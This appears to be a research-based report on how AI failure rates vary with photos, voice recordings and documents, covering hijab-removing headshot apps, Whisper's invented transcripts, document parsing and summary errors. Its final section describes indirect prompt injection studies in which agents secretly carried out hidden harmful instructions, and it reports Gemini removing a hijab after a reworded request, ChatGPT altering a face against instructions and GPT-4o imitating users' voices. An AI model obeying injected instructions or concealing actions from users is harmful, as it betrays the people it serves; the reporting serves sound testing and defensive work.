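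In these few trials, a plain white picture exposed the failure only in ChatGPT, and a missing file exposed it only in Gemini. A vendor that checked only one kind of empty input could have missed the failure in its own product. ChatGPT's results also differed between Kashtanova's attempt and Gangwar's, either because its output is random or because OpenAI had changed something in between.

Gangwar suspected that the failure came from telling ChatGPT both to generate an image and not to ask questions. This fits what Asadi and colleagues found, since in both cases the text stated that a picture existed. When asked, ChatGPT described its output as a hallucinated scene, but a chatbot's account of its own behavior is weak evidence about the cause.

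The BBC later asked OpenAI about violent and sexualized pictures produced by a variant of a widely shared prompt, apparently part of the same trend. OpenAI replied that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. In that statement, OpenAI did not explain why the prompt had produced such pictures.

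Most people who used the prompt wanted to see something strange, so the episode is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would get a disturbing picture after a failed upload. The people who discovered the prompt had also ruled out the most sensible response, asking for the photo again.

### Who is in the picture

An AI system can have difficulty with a sharp, well-lit and complete photo because of who is in it. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Moazzam (2026), a legal researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photos of women wearing hijabs to 25 paid image services, including ones that turn selfies into professional portraits. Twenty-two of the services replaced the hijab with invented hair, although nobody had asked them to remove it. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes keeping a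 distorted piece of the hijab.

The counts differ slightly in Practice Source's *AI Headshot Apps Removed Her Hijab*, which reproduces an article about the same research, but almost every service failed in both accounts. In that account, Moazzam tested more than 25 apps over about a year and repeated some tests after several months. All the apps removed the hijab, though two gave mixed results.

Portrait apps change people's clothes on purpose, so it would help to know whether they also remove turbans and woolen hats. Some of the apps asked users whether to keep their glasses, but none asked about the hijab, which the designers evidently hadn't considered.

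Such an app fails nearly every time for customers who wear a hijab. If they made up 1% of all customers, these failures would add only about one percentage point to the app's overall failure rate, which could still look excellent. A test on 100 randomly chosen customers would have a 37% chance of including no one who wears a hijab.

Individual users have reported other unrequested changes. Naomi Bowman, who has sight in only one eye, asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a photo, and it changed her face and "evened out" her eyes, according to the BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*. It did so again after she explained her eye condition and told it to leave her face alone. The problem also affects people without visible differences, a term that covers scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. Smith (2026), in *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, describes a tool that was asked only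 to add a dog but also altered the writer's face.

In a less certain case, a workplace newsletter in Wales printed a photo of Rhiannon Morgan in which her rare skin condition had largely disappeared. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the pictures. The design company Canva said that it does not automatically retouch photos and was investigating, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026). These stories show that such failures occur, but people report them because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often the failures happen.

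BBC Wales ran a small test in October 2026. Tech Times UK reported that journalists gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and the instruction to "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences from the first photograph and left details such as hair and clothing unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photograph, ChatGPT and Grok complied again, but Gemini refused.

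Trying each photo once can't show whether Gemini's response depends on who is in the photo. If Gemini complied half the time with each picture, one attempt with each would still produce one edit and one refusal half the time. To tell a difference between photos from randomness, a tester has to run each photo many times. Asadi and colleagues, for example, repeated each of their requests for a medical diagnosis 200 times.

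The Guardian tested four chatbots on religious head coverings after a French politician shared a picture of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab on request, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). Gemini refused at first but produced a picture without the hijab when the journalists asked it to make the woman look more "western". Claude replied that it could not edit images and would not remove a hijab even if it could.

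The Guardian used AI-generated portraits, which avoided harming a real person but did not show how the chatbots would treat a real photo. Gemini's first refusal cited a rule against altering images of real people without their permission, so whether a picture appears to show a real person may well affect the result.

Both news organizations asked for the change, whereas Moazzam and Bowman did not. In the journalists' tests, the tool failed by doing what it was asked, and whether that counts as a failure depends on policy. ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress in the Guardian's test, so a vendor whose grader looked only for nudity would have recorded no failures for either tool on the same pictures that led the Guardian to publish a story.

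The paired design from *SnapBench* would give clearer answers. A tester could take portraits of people with scars or head coverings, edit copies to remove those features, and send each version to the tool many times with a harmless request, such as blurring the background. If the tool changed the face or clothing more often in one version than the other, the difference would have to come from the person's appearance. The test would be cheap, and such uploads are probably not rare. Tech Times UK cites an estimate by the charity Changing Faces that visible differences affect some five million people in the UK.

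## Failures that depend on the voice or recording

Recordings vary as much as photos do. One person dictates slowly in a quiet room, and another calls from a bus while a child talks in the next seat. Many voice products first turn speech into text, a step called automatic speech recognition, and then act on the text, so a transcription error carries over into everything the product does next.

### Misheard words and invented speech

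Testers usually measure recognition by word error rate. They compare the system's transcript with a correct one of N words and count the words that the system replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). Then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Word error rate can exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of words. If someone says only "yeah" and the transcript reads "thank you for watching", the system has replaced one word and added three. That is four errors for one spoken word, so the rate is 400%. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, testers usually count characters instead of words.

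A system that writes "this guy" when someone said "the sky" has confused similar sounds. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) calls this mishearing and reserves "hallucination" for text unrelated in sound or meaning to what the speaker said. Readers can often guess the right word from a misheard one, but an invented sentence may read so naturally that they don't suspect an error.

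Word error rate counts both kinds of error the same way. It also differs from the failure rate F(D) because it averages over words rather than recordings. A rate of 5% might mean that every transcript contains a few wrong words, or that one transcript in twenty is nonsense. One wrong word can also reverse the meaning, as when a system turns "no I can" into "no I can't".

### Noise in read speech and in conversation

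That last example comes from *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark called WildASR. The researchers, at Boson AI, tested seven speech recognition systems, including Whisper, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The average error rate was 5.7% on clean recordings of people reading sentences aloud.

The researchers then used software to damage real recordings of both read speech and conversations without changing the words. *SnapBench* used the same paired design for photos. The table gives the average English word error rate of the seven systems.

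| Damage to the recording | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Older mobile phone compression | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Short noise gaps | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Clipping, as when someone shouts into a microphone | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |

The noise gaps were three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, inserted between stretches of speech. They did little harm in read speech, so a vendor that tested only on read speech would have had no reason to worry about them. In conversation, they added almost 68 percentage points to the error rate. Error rates in Japanese and Korean conversation rose from just under 20% to about 140%, which is possible only if the systems added many words nobody had spoken. In Chinese conversation, the error rate rose only from 14.6% to 24.9%.

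The failure rate depends on the combination of noise gaps and conversation, so a vendor needs to know how many recordings have both, not just how many have each. A test that covers each condition separately can still miss the failures.

However, one weak system can distort an average over seven. On read English with a distant microphone, Deepgram's Nova 2 had an error rate of 71.0%, while the other six systems had between 5.1% and 8.9%. Nova 2 also accounts for much of the increase in errors from clipping in read speech. The errors from noise gaps are harder to attribute to one weak system. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps, averaged over the four languages.

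The same kind of damage also affects some recordings more than others. When Tay and colleagues gradually added echo to recordings of people reading aloud, the average error rate of one system, Qwen2-Audio, rose slowly, but the error rate exceeded by its worst tenth of recordings rose much faster. Some users would therefore get very bad transcripts while the average still looked acceptable.

Human listeners made errors on only 4.7% of words in a sample from WildASR, so most of the speech was intelligible. But the benchmark's artificial bursts of noise differ from a real caller's pauses, and it does not measure how often similar bursts occur in deployment.

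### Children, older adults and unfinished sentences

In English, error rates across the seven systems were 18.2% to 29.4% for children but only 0.2% to 2.9% for older adults. They were also fairly low for accented English, at 2.2% to 6.8%.

The Chinese error rates were far higher, at 18.6% to 52.6% for older adults, 7.5% to 62.5% for regional accents and 23.4% to 65.1% for children. Some of the difference comes from the choice of speakers. "Older" meant 50 or over in English, while the Chinese recordings came from conversations among very old people, and the Chinese children were only three to five. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest error rate for all three Chinese groups but the highest of the seven systems on accented English, so a vendor can't assume the best system in one language will be the best in another.

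Even the wording of the request affected some results. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the instruction to transcribe a recording. The wording hardly mattered for English speakers, but for Chinese children the error rates had a standard deviation of 46.1 points across the ten versions.

Cut-off recordings are common in voice products because the software may stop recording before the speaker has finished. Tay and colleagues trimmed recordings in the middle of a sentence or word and found English error rates of 10.6% to 38.1%. Some systems made up the rest of the sentence. After the words "so Putin took the", one added a whole clause about Putin's opinion of the West. A voice assistant that did this to a command might turn "delete" into "delete all" and carry it out.

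Very short recordings were harder still, with English error rates of 38.7% to 73.9% for utterances of fewer than six words. These rates look worse partly because one error in a one-word recording counts as 100%. But some errors were strange. One system responded to a recorded "Yeah" with an apology for being unable to listen to audio files.

Recognition systems did better on other real recordings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 systems on about 17 hours of accented, emotional, noisy and conversational English. The best, from ElevenLabs, had an average error rate of 6.72%, so ordinary variation in English recordings is now a modest problem for at least that system. Selected systems still had error rates between 2.15 and 8.04 percentage points higher for non-native speakers than for native ones.

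Ayllon and colleagues at the voice company Hume AI also looked for signs that developers had tuned their systems to public tests. They silenced names and numbers in public test recordings and checked whether the systems wrote the missing words anyway. They also checked whether the systems reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts. Most of the 11 systems they examined showed at least one of these signs. Such a system may do better on public test recordings than on users' recordings, even if both sound equally clear.

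### From transcripts to finished tasks

A voice product with a low error rate can still fail a customer, since one misheard letter in a name can prevent the customer from logging in. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested whether voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI could complete 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning a product or changing a flight. They checked the company database afterward to see whether each agent had made the right changes.

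With clean audio and American accents, the agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks. With background noise, varied accents, lost fragments of sound and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the same tasks.

Most of the gap between text and voice therefore existed before the researchers made the audio worse. GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed, while the voice agents had to answer almost immediately, so the comparison reflects the limits of real-time conversation more than the effect of recordings. The difference between clean and realistic audio is better evidence for premise 1, although the realistic condition changed several things at once.

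Ray and colleagues also added accents without the other changes. xAI's agent lost 38% of its clean performance, while Google's was nearly unaffected. Customers with unfamiliar accents would have a much worse experience than other customers when using xAI's agent, but would hardly notice a problem with Google's.

The callers in this study were simulated, with a language model writing their lines and a speech generator speaking them. In a review of 91 failed calls, the researchers attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent, so the simulation probably caused some of the rest. The agents are also no longer the newest. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Realtime-2, which has stronger reasoning than the OpenAI model in the study and succeeds it.

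### Invented transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable speech recognition model, has become the best-known source of transcripts containing words nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined its transcripts of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. The study ran more than 13,000 clips through the model, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied false authority.

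In an example from Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added several sentences, including a garbled one in which he surely didn't have a "terror knife" and so killed a number of people. Whisper invented text more often for people whose recordings contained a larger share of silence or other non-speech, so the problem affected speakers with aphasia more often. Hospitals, employers and courts also use speech recognition, and Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* of the harm that errors can do there.

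Whisper generates each piece of a transcript from the audio and the text it has already written. When the audio contains little evidence of speech, the model produces text that was common in its training data. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these invented outputs, probably because Whisper was trained on transcripts of online videos.

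The length of the recording also mattered. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated the same 200 sounds to make clips of different lengths. Whisper invented text for 52.1% of the one-second clips, 11.6% of the ten-second clips and 62.3% of the thirty-second clips. A vendor that tested silence only in ten-second clips would greatly underestimate the problem for someone who leaves a microphone on.

### Why 1% and 40% can both be right

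Koenecke and colleagues measured Whisper's failure rate on recordings of people talking, while Barański and colleagues measured it on recordings without speech. Each rate depends on the recordings used, so neither is a general failure rate for Whisper.

A small calculation shows how easily the mix can move the result. Suppose that a system invents text for 0.5% of recordings with speech and 40% of recordings without it, and that a share s of all recordings contains no speech. Then

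F(D) = 0.005 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s.

The same system fails on 0.5% of recordings if they all contain speech, about 1% if one in 80 is empty, and about 4.5% if a tenth are empty.

Zolkepli measured this variation by searching 8,000 clips from each of several collections for obvious failures: words written where a separate detector found no speech, or the same fragment repeated at least six times. Such failures appeared in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sound with heavy background noise. The rate was 2.94% for recorded meetings, 0.05% for parliamentary speeches and 0.01%, a single clip, for carefully selected read speech.

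The rate was only 0.41% for podcasts and YouTube videos in another collection, GigaSpeech. The material resembles AudioSet's, but GigaSpeech's creators had cut it into segments that contain speech, which removed most of the stretches where Whisper fails. A vendor that prepared its test recordings the same way would also remove most of those stretches.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Whisper's large-v3 version wrote words for 61.9% of Zolkepli's 42 recordings of an empty room, but it wrote something, if only a full stop, for all 42. Software settings can also have a large effect. Whisper's original software can discard a transcript when the model calculates that the recording probably contains no speech, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, does not offer this setting.

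### What the fixes achieved

The simplest remedy is to remove silence and noise from the recording before Whisper processes it. Barański and colleagues added noises to clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly, which raised the word error rate to 104.8%. When the speech detector Silero first cut out the parts without speech, the rate fell to 8.0%. Also deleting common invented phrases from the transcript lowered it to 6.5%. The improvement depends heavily on the detector, since an older one left the rate at 68.3%.

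Other researchers have changed how the model works. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) used extra training to reduce invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80%, with no loss of accuracy on real speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran, without retraining it, and cut the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%.

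A model that never writes anything would score perfectly on silence, so a fair test has to include real speech. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) reduced the average invention rate from 31.31% to 3.74% by applying their method only to recordings that might lack speech. However, the system wrongly rejected between 0.41% and 9.97% of real speech recordings, depending on the model and test set. Applying the method to every recording lowered the invention rate to 2.44% but rejected more real speech.

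Zolkepli found the same trade-off in a version of Whisper that other developers had trained with extra recordings of noise. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room recordings, but it recognized only 41.1% of the phrases that people actually spoke, compared with 69.8% for ordinary large-v3. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both recordings without speech and synthetic recordings in which a voice actually says phrases such as "thank you for watching". The best of the resulting models wrote words for 2.4% of the empty-room recordings, down from 61.9%, and recognized 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

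In empty rooms, the number of clips that caused failures fell from 26 to one. On real voice-free recordings, which Zolkepli had apparently collected because a model had already failed on them, the failure rate fell only from 99.9% to 47.8%. A vendor that tested the new model only in quiet rooms would conclude that the problem was almost solved, but users would still encounter failures when music was playing.

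Changing to a newer system does not remove the problem either. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of noise recordings, compared with 4.5% for the system it introduces. The studies used different recordings and settings, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which fix works better.

### When the model copied the user's voice

Some voice models take in sound and produce sound without first converting speech to text, so the user's voice is part of the conditioning input along with the words. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare instances during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to.

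The card gives no rate for these events and does not identify which recordings set them off. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices. It also added a classifier, a separate program that compares the voice with the approved one while the model is speaking and stops the output if they differ. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests, when the product was available only in a limited alpha release.

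Checking the output has an advantage here because the vendor doesn't have to predict which users or background sounds will trigger the failure. But the 100% figure comes from samples that OpenAI chose, and the classifier might miss a kind of imitation that the samples didn't include. The classifier also stopped some conversations unnecessarily, especially in languages other than English.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the company's next generation of voice models, reports that testers found the models followed company policy on voice cloning and impersonation even before extra safety work. It does not give a rate for unprompted imitation, so the two generations can't be compared on this point.

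### Synthetic speech as test input

OpenAI already had many written tests when it developed GPT-4o. To reuse them, it had a speech generator called Voice Engine read the questions aloud, then scored the text of the model's spoken answers. This method is cheap and lets a vendor test the same question in many voices. GPT-4o did slightly worse on knowledge and reasoning questions with 27 voices from speakers in a wide range of countries than with OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

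The 2024 card describes two weaknesses of this method. A speech generator may misread equations or computer code, so an apparent error by the model may be the generator's. Generated speech may also lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real calls. OpenAI had seen anecdotal evidence that poor audio, noise, echoes and interruptions sometimes weakened the model's safety behavior.

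Tay and colleagues measured how much a test using synthetic speech can miss. They took transcripts of real English-speaking children and used a speech generator to produce the same sentences in childlike voices. Whisper's word error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children. The generator imitated the pitch of a child's voice but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. This result covers one recognition system and one especially difficult group of speakers, so the gap could be much smaller for adults reading aloud.

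By July 2026, OpenAI was using both kinds of recording to test GPT-Live's safety. It built one test from the audio of users who had agreed to share their conversations and another from synthetic speech. Both tests focus on cases the company expected to be difficult. The table compares the previous voice model with GPT-Live-1 in four of the categories. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Category | Real users: previous model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: previous model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
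|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The synthetic test was harder for the previous model in all four categories, because OpenAI had written its questions to cover difficult and rare situations. Synthetic speech therefore does not always make a system look better than it is, since the content of the requests can matter more than how they sound.

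However, the improvements on the synthetic test did not appear in the scores on real conversations. On emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the assistant), the synthetic score improved greatly, while the score on real conversations fell slightly, though the fall was not statistically significant. On mental health, too, only the synthetic score rose. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic test "may not translate to production behavior", and explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with users who keep pushing the model toward unsafe answers.

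The questions differ as well as the voices, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the disagreement comes from the sound. The card also describes transcribing the users' audio before generating the model's response. If the model received only the transcript, the test on real users left out their accents, pauses and background noise.

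## Failures that depend on the document

Someone who uploads a contract and asks for a summary usually sees only the summary. Before writing it, the system must accept the file, extract the text and layout, and select which passages to use if the document is long. An error at any of these steps carries over to the next, and the final answer may read as smoothly as a correct one. OpenAI excluded attachments from its study of replayed conversations, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that test one step at a time.

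### Files the system can't take in

In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) sent five models 893 requests that involved text, images, audio, video and documents. They counted a request as an input failure if the provider rejected it, usually because the model could not process that kind of file. They also counted requests that still failed after five retries, for example because the provider took more than 300 seconds to respond. They did not count wrong answers about files that the model had accepted.

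The input failure rate was 8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash, 30.1% for GPT-5.4, 36.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 37.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover all five kinds of input, not just documents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not accept audio or video, which explains much of the gap between them and the Gemini models.

Only the Gemini models fully supported documents, while the other three accepted only some file types. A model might accept PDF and plain text files, for instance, but reject Word files. Of the benchmark's 152 documents, 63 were PDFs and 48 were Word files. A vendor that tested such a model only on PDFs would miss the input failure that every customer with a Word file would encounter.

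A rejected file at least produces an error message. However, if the surrounding software ignores the error and sends the question without the file, the user will not see the message, and the model may answer as if it had read the document, as many models did with missing pictures. Patel and colleagues tested models through APIs, though, and a finished product that converts Word files before sending them to the model would avoid the problem.

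### Reading the page

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) applies the paired design of *SnapBench* to documents. Its benchmark, PureDocBench, has 1,475 pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Each page comes in three versions with the same content. The first is a clean digital page, the second has simulated damage such as uneven lighting or photocopier marks, and the third is a real phone photo, a photo of a screen or a compressed screenshot.

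The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages how accurately a model reproduces text, formulas and tables. The table shows five of the 58 models and the average for all of them.

| Model | Clean page | Simulated damage | Real photo or screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
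| Dolphin-v2 | 65.9 | 60.2 | 44.9 |
| Average of 58 models | 68.8 | 65.5 | 57.2 |

Simulated damage lowered the average score by 3.3 points, while real photos and screenshots lowered it by 11.6. A vendor that relied on simulated damage would have expected less than a third of the loss on real images. TeleOCR, the best model on clean pages, lost 18 points on the real images, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth place to first. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the real images than on the clean pages.

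These scores measure how closely an extracted page matches the original, not how often a user gets a wrong answer. Even a small omission can lead to a wrong answer. On one clean page with environmental, social and governance scores, a model left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight but kept all three scores. If a second model then answered questions from the extracted text, it could attach a score to the wrong label, and the user would have to open the original page to notice.

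Some changes from a digital original make a document much harder to read than others do. In *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), specialized models read flat, evenly lit scans almost as accurately as digital pages, but pages photographed at a sharp angle were among the hardest. A vendor of a document reader could therefore group scans with clean files but would need a separate stratum for phone photos. In the invented photo-restoration example, by contrast, scans were the stratum that failed.

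Handwriting is harder still. In *WildHandBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents, including letters, medical records and tables. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.85%, compared with 96.34% for the top model on a leading benchmark of mostly printed documents. People given one attempt and no outside help scored 77.09%, which suggests they also found much of the handwriting difficult. Some pages were taken from the internet after people had discussed how to decipher them, so they are probably harder to read than an ordinary shopping list.

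The two scores come from different documents and different models. *METATR* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it reports the same model's results on both kinds of writing. Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate of 17.6% on printed documents and 28.5% on handwritten ones. The collection includes medieval manuscripts, and its printed pages were evidently much harder than those on which the leading models score above 90%.

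Zhang and colleagues also classified the models' mistakes. For each mistake, they used a separate language model to calculate whether the wrong text was more probable than the correct text. If it was, they concluded that the model had written likely text instead of what was in the document. They also counted any text the model had added that matched nothing in the document. Together, these two kinds of error made up 63% to 91% of the models' mistakes, measured by length, and 49% of people's.

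When people could not read part of a document, they tended to leave a gap, so a reader could see where to check the original. Models filled in fluent text instead. If a model changes an unusual dose on a handwritten prescription to a common one, the reader has no sign that the dose needs checking.

### Selecting from a long document

A model's input limit is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A limit of 128,000 tokens is roughly 100,000 English words, and the documents in a large court case can be several times longer. The software then has to cut the text, process it in pieces or search it for relevant passages. If it misses a contract clause that contains an exception, the answer may be faithful to the selected passages and still be wrong about the contract.

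*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 civil rights cases with summaries by legal experts. The cases ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. When a case was too long for a model, the researchers cut text from the end of each document. The accuracy score of Gemma 3 27B, which has a limit of 128,000 tokens, fell from 53.8 on the shortest cases to 34.1 on the longest. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could read every case in full, fell by only about 10%.

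Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models, covered only 55% of the facts that the experts had included, and about 67% of the checklist facts in its summaries matched the experts'. Most models were more likely to omit information than to invent it, and they often missed uncommon but important items such as settlements. Someone reading a summary that omits a settlement could assume the case never settled.

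When a model went through the documents in pieces and extracted facts from each, coverage was on average 28 percentage points higher than in the top models' summaries. So the missing information was in the files, and the models could find it when they read less at a time. Part of the gain may have come from the format, since a list of facts can include more than a summary. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may miss less.

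### Statements the document doesn't support

The system may read and select everything correctly and still write something that isn't in the document. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting such errors, measures how often this happens. It gives models the plain text of an article, asks for a summary based only on that text, and uses its own detection model to judge the result. The reported rate is the share of summarized articles whose summary failed, so it estimates F(D) for Vectara's mix of articles.

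In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700 new ones, many of them longer and more difficult. Hallucination rates were much higher on the new set, although Vectara had also changed the instructions slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. A customer who had chosen a model by its rate on the old articles would have expected too few hallucinations on technical manuals.

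Rates of unsupported statements also differed between subjects such as law, medicine and sports, and the pattern was similar across models. Rates were higher for complex texts and generally rose with length. Vectara supplied plain text, so its rates exclude mistakes in reading the page. If a system misread 5% of documents and independently made an unsupported statement in 5% of its answers, almost 10% of its answers would be affected by at least one of these errors.

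Longer output is more likely to contain an error, even if the error rate per sentence stays the same. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written medical notes. The clinicians found invented information in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of these inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing invented information, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain some, as would about 59% of 60-sentence notes. Errors probably cluster in the harder notes, which would make the true shares lower. A test that asks only for short answers, as many benchmarks do, would miss much of this risk.

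Unsupported claims were also the main problem in summaries of clinical trials. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports that three models generally conveyed statistics correctly when the trial record contained them, but regularly added claims the record did not support. This result rests on one person's scoring of 51 pairs of summaries.

Models may also invent answers to questions about a document when it doesn't contain the answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts and asked 35 open-weight models about people, things or details that the documents did not mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other strong models did so 5% to 7% of the time. The lowest rate was nearly three times as high at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model's rate was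 above 10%.

Only 11 of the 35 models could take 200,000 tokens, so part of this increase may come from comparing different models. But length can also greatly affect a single model. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes an earlier round of the same test, in which GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10.2% of such questions at 32,000 tokens and 78.6% at 200,000. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2%. A vendor therefore has to test its own model at the lengths its customers use.

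Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts in a document and still invent facts that the document doesn't contain. A test can't detect this weakness if the document answers every question. The effect on customers depends on how often they ask about something that isn't in the document. If 2% of questions have no answer there and the model invents one for 10% of those, customers will get an invented answer to 1 question in 500.

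Readers can't rely on awkward writing to spot an unfaithful summary. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people compared human summaries of five kinds of material with summaries by five recent models. They rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and useful content, but found those by two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, more coherent.

A summary's score also depends on how the grader defines an unsupported statement. On one set of scientific articles, human summaries scored worse than the models' average when Liu and colleagues checked them only against the source. They scored better when the check also accepted facts from elsewhere, because the human writers had often added correct background. A general reader may welcome added background, but a lawyer checking what a contract contains may not.

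### Instructions hidden in documents

People often upload documents that someone else wrote, such as a job application or an invoice. The model receives the document and the user's request together, and it may mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction. Security researchers call a deliberate attempt to cause this an indirect prompt injection. If the system only summarizes documents, an injected instruction might make the summary misleading. The danger is greater with an agent, which can also take actions such as sending messages or changing files.

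*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled part of an email, file or web page that an agent had to process. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

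An agent may also do what the user asked while carrying out the hidden instruction. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist such attacks, examined 140 attacks that still succeeded against its model. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only that task would find nothing wrong.

Another benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found much higher rates. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as judged by a simpler automatic check. Newer or larger models were not always safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

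### Accidental and adaptive inputs

A vendor can estimate from a sample of uploads how often customers submit blurred pages or long contracts. If the vendor makes its system better at reading blurred pages, customers do not take blurrier photos in response. The failure rate in that stratum falls, and the formula for strata gives the new overall rate.

Attackers change their methods in response to defenses. In an invented example, half of all attacks are of one kind and half of another, and each kind succeeds 10% of the time. The vendor then blocks the first kind completely. With the old shares, the formula gives a new success rate of 5%. But if the attackers all switch to the second kind, the rate stays at 10%. The mix of inputs now depends on the defense, so a sample taken before the change no longer represents that mix.

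*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers adapted their attacks to eight published defenses and got past each one more than half the time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a system look safer than it is, and recommends also testing with an attacker that adjusts to the defense.

Even for an unchanged model, the failure rate depends on which attacks the testers try. Dziemian and colleagues later took 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one model and ran them on all the models in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them, five times its rate in the competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45%.

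The attacker's training can also skew comparisons between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker it had trained against Claude models, and therefore advises caution in comparing results across models. A low attack success rate for another developer's model could mean that the model is robust, or that the attacker was trained against different models.

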